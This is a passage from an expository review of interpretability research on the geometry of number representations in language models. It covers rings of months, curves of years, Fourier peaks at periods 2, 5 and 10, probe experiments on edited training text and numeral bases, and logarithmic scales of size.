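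The theory gives a position to each month but not to the points in between, so a smooth ring drawn through the words can suggest more structure than the model has. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an internal vector steadily around the ring at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed very little near each day and quickly between days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring, but naming an hour of the day moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as a phrase like "very rainy" did. The ring thus resembles the cyclic order of seven days, or addition modulo 7, more than the continuous passage of time.

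Years don't wrap around, since 2020 is not next to 1700. Karkada and colleagues prove that when scores fall exponentially with the distance between years, the coordinates are still sine and cosine waves, but the waves no longer fit a whole number of times into the range. The slowest wave climbs through most of the range, which puts the years roughly in order. The next forms an arch, and the two together make an open, horseshoe-shaped curve. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add the ripples that other researchers had noticed in language models' vectors for years and numbers.

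Enough waves added together approximate a straight line well, so a linear probe can read the year from these vectors. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the rest. Probes recovered the year more precisely as they used more waves, until they had about as many waves as training examples and began to overfit. Recovering years from a large language model with a probe is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned more about years than which words appear near each other.

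The vectors depart from the theory in informative ways. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about them. Neither arithmetic nor the calendar sets those years apart. Gemma's vectors also show a trace of how numbers are written. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar vectors.

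### Removing the months from each other's company

The ring of months still forms when the co-occurrences between months are erased, so it doesn't come simply from months appearing beside each other. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months again formed a ring in the right order. The inner products between them were close to the original scores, even though those scores had been removed from the table.

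Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. People write "ski" more in winter, near "December", and "beach" more in summer, near "August". In their model each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at 0 and averages out to zero over the year. Suppose two words depend on each other only through the season. Averaging over the year then gives a co-occurrence score that depends only on how far apart their favourite times are, which is the symmetry that produces a ring. And the ring belongs to all the seasonal words together. Its eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, while the erased part of the table stays at 12 × 12 = 144 entries out of 625 million.

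The model has only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, too few for the vectors to reproduce the whole table, including the zeros. It keeps the strong patterns that many words share, and these put December near January regardless of the entry for that pair.

A smaller version of the test used only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero, and the months still came out in order. When Karkada and colleagues replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months no longer came out in order. This control shows that the procedure doesn't produce a ring of months from just any set of words. It also suggests that the ring depends little on the numbering of the months, since "one" to "twelve" were all included. It is not evidence about whether number words form a circle of their own.

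The researchers picked the ten seasonal words by how strongly their vectors lined up with the cycle of months, which makes the success with those words a little less impressive. But the test on the full vocabulary involved no such selection, and randomly chosen helper words also reduced the error as their number grew, only more slowly.

### Chords and stars

In October 2026 Storan and colleagues extended the theory from rings and lines to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry group is a set of rearrangements that one can combine and undo, such as all the rotations of a ring. Storan and colleagues prove that if none of a group's rearrangements of a family of words changes the co-occurrence scores, then the words' coordinates consist of certain basic patterns that belong to the group (entries of its irreducible representations). For the rotations of a ring, these patterns are sine and cosine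 waves.

Their most useful example for numbers comes from music. They counted which of the 24 major and minor chords follow one another closely in 371 chorales by Bach. The scores from these counts change fairly little when every chord moves up by the same number of semitones, or when an operation swaps major with minor chords. A table with both symmetries built in accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that. The predicted positions of the chords matched the real ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

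Like the months, the twelve major chords form a ring. Moving up a semitone works like adding 1 modulo 12, but neighbouring chords on the ring are seven semitones apart, as C and G are. Musicians call this order the circle of fifths. If we number the chords by semitones, this order and the semitone order fit addition modulo 12 equally well, because multiplying by 7 turns one into the other and, like tripling the last digits, preserves all sums. Arithmetic alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the circle of fifths. The preference comes from Bach's music, which often has chords a fifth apart near each other.

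For items arranged on a sphere, the theory predicts a spherical representation, along with finer patterns that correspond to the faster waves on a ring. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that most of the models they studied, with around 100 billion parameters, contain a decodable map of the night sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the vectors for 188 stars and constellations and found the finer patterns, in the predicted order, in five of seven models.

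They also looked for the sphere in ordinary text. In a general Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky, because the names mostly occur in other senses. Four old star guides, totalling 131,000 words, yielded a rough sphere, with an average similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, against 0.22 for shuffled ones. The researchers had chosen these four from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences tracked the sky, so some agreement was to be expected. Still, the comparison shows that long texts about the stars reflect the geometry of the sky when the writers go through it region by region, but not necessarily otherwise.

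Other shapes seem to follow the same rule. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the rule to trees of concepts, where words co-occur less the further apart they are.

### From textual origin to textual content

One could argue that the months' vectors represent only text, because co-occurrence is enough to produce the ring. We could then explain the ring without mentioning seasons, and would have no reason to say that it is about them.

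An explanation that mentions only the word counts is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out why the counts have that symmetry. December appears near "ski" because people ski in winter and write about it then. The variable t in the equation above is the time of year, and a world without seasons would have produced different text and no ring of this kind.

Erasing the co-occurrences between months provides some evidence against the textual reading. After the change, each pair of months occurred together in the table no more often than chance predicts, but the vectors did not match this. If the distances between the months' vectors represent how often those months occur together in the training data, the vectors are wrong, although they are still accurate as a record of the calendar. A defender of the textual reading can answer that the vectors represent the broad pattern of co-occurrence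 across all 25,000 words, which they summarise correctly. The experiment therefore counts only against the narrowest version of the textual reading, in which the distance between two months' vectors represents how often that pair occurs together.

By contrast, the vectors' kinks at the world wars match the text where it departs from the even spacing of the years. The vectors are accurate if they represent how people write about years, but slightly distorted if they represent time. As with the bent number line, knowing where the distortion came from doesn't settle which of the two they represent.

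The ring also need not represent the seasons just because they ultimately cause it. A household's heating bills rise and fall because of the seasons, but a ledger of the bills records money. Karkada and colleagues write that language models "develop a form of perceptual grounding", giving the example of a colour wheel learned from text. If grounding means that the vectors are about colours, this claim is stronger than their results support. They have shown that a model can learn the arrangement of the colours or the months from text. Whether the model then uses the ring to calculate with months is a separate question.

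### From months to plain integers

The proofs concern word embeddings and not language models, whose vectors depend on much longer stretches of text, so the agreement with Gemma is an observation that doesn't follow from the theorems. The simplest version of the proofs also assumes that the table of scores has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues of Wikipedia's table are negative. Karkada and colleagues have a weaker assumption that allows for this. Their predictions from the simple version match the shapes and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not the absolute sizes.

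A more serious limitation for the question of arithmetic is that they measured the symmetry for months and years but not for plain integers. They mention number lines as another case where it might hold, but their years don't represent numbers in general. They deleted all numerals with commas from the text, so a numeral like 1776 in the remaining text is usually a date. Dates have a clear reason for the symmetry, because people write about events together with other events of the same period. For quantities, the symmetry would mean that 99 and 100 appear together, relative to chance, about as often as 57 and 58 do. That seems doubtful, since people use 100 as a round figure and almost never use 58 that way.

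A curved number line can also arise without co-occurrence patterns. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small model to report the largest number so far in random sequences of numbers from 1 to 1,000. Every number was equally likely at every position, whatever came before it, so the sequences contained no co-occurrence pattern to learn. The model still arranged the numbers along a curve, with roughly the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues found in text, and Hindupur and colleagues can't yet explain why. So a curve like this in a language model could come from co-occurrence, but its shape doesn't prove that it did. Plain integers need separate experiments, especially since Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in counts of how often each number appears.

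## How much comes from token frequency, from context and from practice at addition?

A model could learn the cycles in its number vectors from how often people write each number, from the words and numbers around it, or from worked sums. Fu and colleagues separated these sources by editing a model's training text and training other models only on addition. They found that frequency alone produces a visible cycle of ten, but that a simple probe can read a number's last digit from its vector only if the model has also learned from context or from the right kind of addition.

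### A cycle of ten in plain counts

The usual tool for finding cycles is the Fourier spectrum. Take the vectors for the numbers 0 to N − 1 in order, and measure how closely each coordinate follows a wave of a given period. If e(n) is the vector for n, the strength of the wave with frequency ν, and so with period 1/ν, is

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

where the sum runs over all N numbers. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so it doesn't matter where the wave starts. The squared size of F(ν), added up over all coordinates, is the power at that period, and a peak is a period with much more power than its neighbours. Adding the power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T gives Φ_T, the total for all patterns that repeat every T numbers.

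*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and similar patterns in other models. Fu and colleagues then found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every text-trained system they examined, from Llama and DeepSeek models to the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same peaks appeared without a model when the researchers replaced each number's vector with a count of how often the number occurs. The peaks are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that predicting text teaches a model something about the structure of numbers.

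Round numbers can explain this, since their extra uses make the counts jump at every tenth number. A wave of period 10 can line up with all of these jumps, but so can waves of period 5, 2.5 and 2, because 10 is a whole multiple of each. A peak at period 2 therefore doesn't require people to use even numbers more than odd ones in general. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) linked roundness to 10, 5 and 2 in Dutch, English, German and French texts.

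A number's frequency is a poor guide to its last digit, though. In the British National Corpus, 3 is more common than 100, so no frequency cut-off separates the round numbers from the rest. There is also little reason to expect numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 7 to differ in frequency.

### Why a peak is not enough

To test whether the vectors contain the last digit, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to name the remainder of n after division by T, written n mod T. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which removes the effect of guessing:

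κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

With ten possible remainders, a guesser is right 10% of the time and scores 0%. A probe with 55% accuracy scores 50%, and a perfect probe scores 100%. Scores slightly below zero mean the probe did worse than guessing.

Each number here was a single token, which matters because the vector of a single-token number contains nothing about its last digit until training puts it there. When a model reads each digit as a separate token, the digits are already in the input. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, studied models of this kind and found that a probe recovered remainders that depend only on the last few digits just as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one.

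Fu and colleagues proved that a large peak doesn't guarantee a readable remainder. Their proof places each number on a line at

e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of whole times T goes into n. A sets the distance between numbers with different remainders, and B spreads out numbers that share one. With T = 3, A = 1 and the nine numbers from 0 to 8, the positions are:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
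|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Position if B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Position if B = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With B = 0.1, cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 sort all nine numbers correctly by remainder. With B = 1, the numbers 2, 4 and 6 share position 2 despite having three different remainders, and the best possible probe classifies only five of the nine numbers correctly.

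The period-3 power, Φ₃, is 6 in both cases because it depends only on the average position of each remainder group. Those averages are 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1 when B is 0.1, and 1, 2 and 3 when B is 1, so they are one unit apart in both cases. The extra spread within the groups when B is 1 adds power only at other periods, and the period-3 wave is still the strongest. With a larger B and a longer range of numbers, the best linear probe's accuracy falls almost to chance. For remainders after division by 10 and the numbers from 0 to 999, it is at most 10.9%.

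Conversely, if Φ_T is zero, the groups have the same average, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of probes that work by separating averages, but not of every linear classifier. For example, suppose the numbers 0 to 5 are at positions 0, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 1. The positions of the even numbers and of the odd numbers both average 1, so there is no power at period 2, yet a cut-off at 0.5 sorts five of the six numbers correctly. In practice this hardly matters, because all the text-trained systems have the peaks and differ in whether a probe can read the remainders.

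### Editing the training text

To find out what makes the remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, changing one feature of the training at a time. The most drastic edit replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. Each number stayed as common as before but was no longer related to the text around it.

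Another edit kept the words in place but replaced the numbers among them with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, in its original order. This separated the numbers from their contexts but kept their sequences realistic. Other versions left the text unchanged and limited the model's context to either a fixed number of tokens or a stretch containing only a few numbers.

| Training condition | κ for the remainder after division by 10 |
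|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens in view | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in view | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens in view | 51.7 |
| 4 tokens in view | 47.4 |
| One number in view | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens in view | 40.6 |
| Numbers detached from their contexts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | chance |

The peaks hardly changed in any of these conditions. Token frequency alone is therefore enough to produce them, but not enough for the probe to recover a number's last digit. With the original text, the probe was correct about 87% of the time.

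A model whose context never contains two numbers reaches 45.0 from the surrounding words, and a model given numbers in realistic order but among the wrong words reaches 28.8. Each source therefore gives some of the same information, so the scores can't be added up as shares of a whole. The one-number condition also ends the context halfway to the next number, which removes words as well as numbers, so missing numbers don't account for the whole drop from 85.4.

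People use both 40 and 70 for estimates, so the two would appear among similar words. The similarity between 43 and 73 is less obvious, and the experiments don't identify its source. English ordinals are one possible clue, because "rd" can follow 43 and 73 but not 44 or 74. This clue would also help a model that sees only two tokens at a time. It comes from how people write and pronounce numbers rather than from how large the numbers are.

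When Fu and colleagues then trained two of these models on addition, the one that had learned from the original text improved much faster than the one that had learned from resampled numbers. Readable remainders may have helped, but resampling had also destroyed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text.

### The same text in different networks

The text alone doesn't determine the geometry. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, on the same 10 billion tokens. Its number vectors had more power at period 10 than those of the standard language model, but probes for the remainders stayed near chance. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, which suggests that its number vectors contained little information beyond frequency. It is the closest real case to the number line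 bent by word frequency.

LSTMs with 4 and 12 layers failed alike, so size didn't explain the failure. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input forward alongside its output, raised κ for the last digit to 39. Two newer recurrent designs, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, did almost as well as the Transformer, the standard design. The Transformer's score also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. It was 85.4 with one optimizer and 72.1 with another.

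Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3, and vectors computed from a table of pointwise mutual information scored 27.1. The kind of co-occurrence that explains the ring of months therefore also makes the last digit of a plain integer partly readable. Most of the readable structure in the Transformer depends on something these simpler methods don't extract from the text.

### Practice at addition

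A model can also learn the cycles without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, using a tokenizer that splits long numbers into groups of three digits. Each number in 358,700 + 120,650 = 479,350, for example, has two tokens. To produce the last token, the model has to learn that 700 and 650 give 350, with 1 to carry. This is addition modulo 1000, and because 1000 = 2³ × 5³, a number's remainder after division by 1000 also determines its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The models used the same vectors for reading and writing numbers, so training on these sums directly shaped the number vectors. Probes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect with both optimizers.

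Sums that stayed below 1000 had no such effect, and the probes stayed near chance. Every number in these sums was a single token, and nothing had to wrap around. The spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random starting point. With one optimizer, a model trained from one starting point suddenly learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, while a model trained from another never did.

These two experiments also differ in the range of sums, so Fu and colleagues compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits led to the usual cycles, while the one that gives most numbers their own token led to none. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because with a vocabulary of up to a million numbers, the model sees each one far less often. Still, the result fits the explanation that splitting numbers into groups makes the model learn sums that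 wrap around.

The single-token result agrees with an earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues. They trained GPT-2-XL from scratch to add numbers up to 260, each a single token, and found no periodic features. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% when the same model was first trained on text. A smaller version reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed number vectors from a text-trained model. So training on text produced a geometry that makes addition easier to learn, and practice at these sums did not. Causal interventions are needed to test whether a trained model uses the periodic part of that geometry to calculate.

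### Base fifteen and base sixteen

If the cycles come from the way numbers are split and written, a different base should produce different cycles. Fu and colleagues tested this with six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. Arithmetic is the same in both bases, so the numeral system must have determined these periods.

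In base 16 the probes stayed at chance, and the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues explain this by coprime factors, which share no divisor except 1. Since 15 is the product of the coprime factors 3 and 5, a remainder after division by 15 is equivalent to a pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, 14 leaves remainders of 2 and 4, and no other number below 15 leaves that pair. Addition can be done separately on each remainder, so a model can replace one large problem with two smaller independent ones. To add 14 and 8 modulo 15, it can add 2 and 2 modulo 3, which gives 1, and 4 and 3 modulo 5, which gives 2. The only number below 15 with remainders 1 and 2 is 7, which is the answer.

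Sixteen doesn't split this way because its only factors apart from 1 and itself are 2, 4 and 8, and no two of them are coprime. For example, 3 and 11 leave the same remainder when divided by 2, 4 or 8, so these remainders aren't enough to distinguish them.

I doubt that this is the whole explanation. A model that adds in base 16 could still benefit from knowing whether a digit is even, because two odd digits always add to an even digit if there is no carry. The argument from addition modulo 1000 would also lead us to expect periods of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in base 16, since these all divide 16.

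Other tasks show that a network can learn remainders even in a base without coprime factors. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small Transformers to find the largest number that divides two others. In base 2, which has no coprime factors either, the model learned to recognise divisibility by powers of 2 up to 64. In base 10, it first learned divisibility by products of powers of 2 and 5. With some larger bases, it later learned divisibility by small primes that don't divide the base, such as 3 in base 1000.

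Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a task that determined which remainders their models learned, while the number base mainly affected how easily the models learned them. The models started with an odd number and repeatedly tripled it, added one and halved the result until it was even. They then halved that number until it was odd again. The number of repetitions depends on the starting number's remainder after division by powers of 2. Charton and Narayanan trained one model in each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in the best bases, including 16, but all the models learned the same classes of numbers in the same order.

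The base-11 model, for instance, solved nearly all inputs that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and fewer than 1% of the rest. In base 11, you can't tell from the last digit whether a number is odd or even. These results come from the models' answers, not from probes of their vectors, so they don't directly contradict the base-16 result. But they show that a network can learn remainders that are hard to read from a number's digits if those remainders help enough with the task.

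### The privilege of ten

Ten has no special status in arithmetic, but it clearly has one in the models trained on text. In the 300-million-parameter Transformer, κ was 96.1 for division by 2, 63.5 for division by 5 and 85.4 for division by 10, but near chance for 3, 7 and 9. Fu and colleagues also probed finished models of very different sizes on single-token numbers, with these values of κ:

| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
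|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

GPT-2's scores fall as divisibility depends on more of a number's written digits. Divisibility by 2, 5 or 10 depends only on the last digit, by 4 on the last two, and by 8 on the last three, while divisibility by 3, 7 or 9 depends on all the digits. Ordering the divisors this way has no special significance in arithmetic.

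The larger models depart from this pattern. Remainders after division by 3 are almost perfectly readable in Llama-3-8B, and in DeepSeek-V3 even remainders for 7 and 9 are readable. The advantage of ten is strongest in small models and nearly gone in the largest one. Large models may learn more arithmetic from text, or they may learn more conventions, since 12, 24, 36 and 60 are all common in text and all multiples of 3. Only the 300-million-parameter models were trained on the edited corpora, so it is unknown why the larger models have these additional readable remainders.

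In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested in another way whether models favor base 10. They wrote the numbers from 1 to 2000 in various bases and trained probes to recover every digit from a model's internal vectors, representing each digit as a position on a circle. In base 10, the probes got all the digits right for 91% of test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In other bases, accuracy was typically no more than 20%, although it was higher in base 5.

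Unlike Llama 3, Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, so a number's last token directly gives its last digit. Levy and Geva suggest that models represent numbers in base 10 because they often need a number's digits in the training text. The corpus edits support this, since removing the connection between numbers and the words around them made the last digit much harder to read out, though still possible.

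Given these results, token frequency can't be the only source of the structure, because frequency alone leaves the remainders unreadable. Arithmetic can't be the only source either, because it has a cycle for every whole number from 2 upwards and gives no reason for small models to learn the cycles of 2, 5 and 10 first. The numeral system does give a reason, and in the addition experiments it determined which cycles the models learned, even without ordinary text. Its influence is harder to isolate in ordinary text, because people also follow that system when they round to tens, form ordinals and split long numbers.

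### Last digits and remainders

As with the traced map, knowing that the numeral system helped produce the structure doesn't settle what the structure represents. Training a model only on correct sums wouldn't settle it either. The single-token sums never exceeded 999, so they fit ordinary addition, addition modulo 1000 and addition modulo 1111 equally well. These rules disagree only on larger sums. For 600 + 700 they give 1300, 300 and 189. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply a more general version of this problem to language models. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a rule called "quus", which agrees with "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has added only smaller numbers could have been following either rule. Barman and colleagues argue that success on any finite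 set of examples likewise leaves open which rule a model has learned. A model's vectors can provide further evidence, since a circle with 1000 places differs from one with 1111, but the models trained on single-token sums developed no consistent geometry.

When a number's remainder after division by ten can be read from its vector, the vector may simply be recording the last digit, because in base ten the two are always the same. Longer numbers help a little to separate them. In 479,350, the token 479 has the same starting vector as it does when it stands alone, but its 9 is now the thousands digit and not the remainder of the whole number after division by ten. This fits the view that the vector records a digit, though it could also be recording the remainder of 479 as a count of thousands.

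## Does the learned scale of size follow quantities, numerals or frequencies?

Language models can usually tell that 907 is larger than 7, even though both numbers share a place on the circle of last digits, so they must also represent size somehow. Researchers have described this representation as a logarithmic scale, as a value that a linear probe can read, as a separate circle for each digit, and as a mixture of sine waves. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the methods behind them pick out different parts of the same vectors. It is harder to tell whether the scale follows quantities, numerals or frequencies, since larger numbers have longer numerals and are usually rarer.

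### What a logarithmic scale keeps and loses

On a logarithmic scale, each number's position is its logarithm. With base-ten logarithms, 1 is at 0, 10 is at 1, 100 is at 2 and 1,000 is at 3. The distance between two numbers then depends only on their ratio:

| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Distance on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.301 |
| 110 and 120 | 10 | 1.09 | 0.038 |
| 910 and 920 | 10 | 1.01 | 0.005 |
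| 450 and 900 | 450 | 2 | 0.301 |

The logarithmic scale keeps numbers in order and turns equal ratios into equal distances, but it doesn't do the same for equal differences. Adding two positions on the scale corresponds to multiplying the numbers, because log(ab) = log a + log b, so moving 0.301 to the right on a base-10 scale always doubles a number. Adding positions doesn't correspond to adding the numbers, since the positions of 6 and 8 sum to the position of 48, not 14.

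We could recover every number from its position on the logarithmic scale if the positions were exact, but not if they are noisy. An error of 0.01 in position changes a number by about 2.3%, which is about a quarter of a unit near 10 and about 12 units near 500. A noisy logarithmic scale is therefore precise enough to compare 300 with 700, but not to calculate 347 + 285.

### Four descriptions of the same vectors

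In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a scale using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without giving it the numbers' values. They then measured the gaps between groups of numbers around successive powers of ten. Each gap would be ten times the previous one if spacing followed quantity, and the same size (a factor of 1) if spacing were logarithmic. The factors for six models ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, which is strong compression, although in Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were barely in order along the direction.

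They then tried a supervised method, which is given the numbers and finds the direction that best predicts them. The factors rose to between 1.15 and 14.9. Mistral 7B went from almost perfectly logarithmic to roughly linear, though the new estimate had a wide margin of error and came from a different layer. Whether the scale appears logarithmic therefore depends partly on whether the method finds the direction of largest variation or the direction that best predicts quantity.

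AlQuabeh and colleagues' choice of numbers also makes size hard to separate from length. The groups are 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on, and the average number of digits rises by almost exactly one with each group. A direction that tracked only the number of digits would therefore also give a factor of about 1. As a control, they used random strings of letters that took up as many tokens as the numbers. In GPT-2 Large, the strings showed almost no order. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 2.8B, however, the strings' rank correlation with an ordering based mostly on length was 0.89, not far below the 0.96 and 0.94 for numbers.

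Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) uses a linear probe to predict a number's base-2 logarithm. "Linearly" in the title therefore describes the probe, not the spacing of the numbers, and does not contradict a logarithmic scale. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same target. Cacioli cites the work of Zhu and colleagues as evidence for linear over logarithmic spacing, but they used the logarithm in all their experiments and so never compared the two.

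One study used probes to read the values of numbers from the internal vectors of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, using sums of numbers with two to ten digits. The readings correlated strongly with the true logarithms, but fewer than half were within 1% of the actual number. In LLaMA-2-7B, the readings mostly followed the number of digits in the first layer but were close to the true values by layer 10. Shifting Mistral's vectors along the probe's direction made its answer larger in up to 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515. The direction therefore affects the output, though the researchers counted any larger answer as a success.

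Levy and Geva recovered numbers digit by digit, using one circle per digit. When they tried to recover the whole value from a single circle with 2,000 places, they succeeded for fewer than 1% of numbers. Neighbouring places on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the failure rules out a precise circle but not a rough scale of size. They also moved one digit halfway around its circle in Llama 3 8B, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. They acknowledge that the model may also store numbers in other ways.

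*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe built from sine and cosine waves on numbers it had not seen in training. In most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models studied, the probe identified the exact number almost perfectly from the token's embedding, and it beat both a linear and a logarithmic probe. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found similar wave patterns in later layers, both in sums and in ordinary sentences about cooking or medicine. OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its embeddings hardly showed the pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without a strong wave pattern in its embeddings.

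A made-up example shows how one model could produce all of these results. Suppose each number's vector has one coordinate equal to three times its base-ten logarithm, and two more that place its last digit on a circle of radius 0.2. The numbers 3 and 300 are then about 6 apart, almost entirely because of the logarithm. But 300 and 301 are 0.12 apart, nearly all of it from the circle, so 301 is farther from 300 than 310 is, at 0.04. PCA on widely spaced numbers would show a logarithmic scale in these vectors, but telling 300 from 301 would require the circle.

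### Why small numbers might get more room

A theory from the study of perception, efficient coding, offers a reason for the compression. A system with limited precision does best to spend it on the cases that come up most often. Suppose people write each number n with a frequency proportional to 1/n. The mentions of numbers between a and b then add up to roughly

∫ (1/n) dn = ln b − ln a,

which is also the distance between a and b on a logarithmic scale. Equal stretches of the scale therefore cover equal numbers of mentions.

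Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77, so a number twice as large was about 59% as common, compared with 50% under a 1/n rule. With the 0.77 exponent, numbers with one, two and three digits get about 20%, 30% and 50% of the mentions, whereas under the 1/n rule each group gets closer to a third. If equal stretches of the scale should cover equal shares of the mentions, the best scale would follow n^0.23, which gives large numbers more room than a logarithm does. But when Cacioli fitted scales of the form n^β to the models, β was about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm.

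So the models compress large numbers more than this simple version of the argument implies they should. Cacioli counts any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 as close enough to predict a roughly logarithmic scale, and suggests that models compress numbers further because the same vectors also have to hold everything else about a word. The evidence is correlational, since Cacioli did not retrain a model on text with different frequencies. Even if efficient coding is the right explanation, it would mean that frequency causes the spacing, not that the scale represents frequency.

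### Distances among twenty-six numbers

For the main test, Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences each, averaged each number's vectors, and compared the distances between all 325 pairs with the logarithmic and plain differences between the numbers. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, logarithmic differences explained 83 to 88% of the variation and plain differences 14 to 32%. Logarithmic differences also fit better in all of the upper 16 layers, in both Llama and Mistral. To separate size from written form, Cacioli divided the variation between logarithmic size and the number of digits. Size accounted for 55 to 63% and digit count for 8 to 15%.

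That leaves frequency, which is harder to rule out. If frequency fell exactly as 1/n^0.77, then

log(rarity of n) = 0.77 × log n + a constant,

so a scale of rarity would be a logarithmic scale of size with slightly shorter gaps. No comparison of distances could separate the two. Only numbers that depart from the rule can do so, above all round numbers and their neighbours, and the 26 numbers include almost none of these pairs. Above 10, all of them except 15 are multiples of ten. The near-absence of other last digits also means that the test had little chance of finding the waves that Kadlčík and colleagues found.

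Cacioli tested the role of frequency with a control set of 26 nouns, matched to the numbers by the probability the model assigned them. The nouns did not form a scale. The distances between them correlated with meaning at 0.41 to 0.66, but with frequency at only 0.04 to 0.17. This is good evidence that frequency doesn't arrange every set of words into a line. It is weaker evidence about numbers, because nouns differ in meaning in so many ways that a small effect of frequency could easily go undetected. A more direct test would include each number's own frequency in the analysis, alongside its size and digit count.

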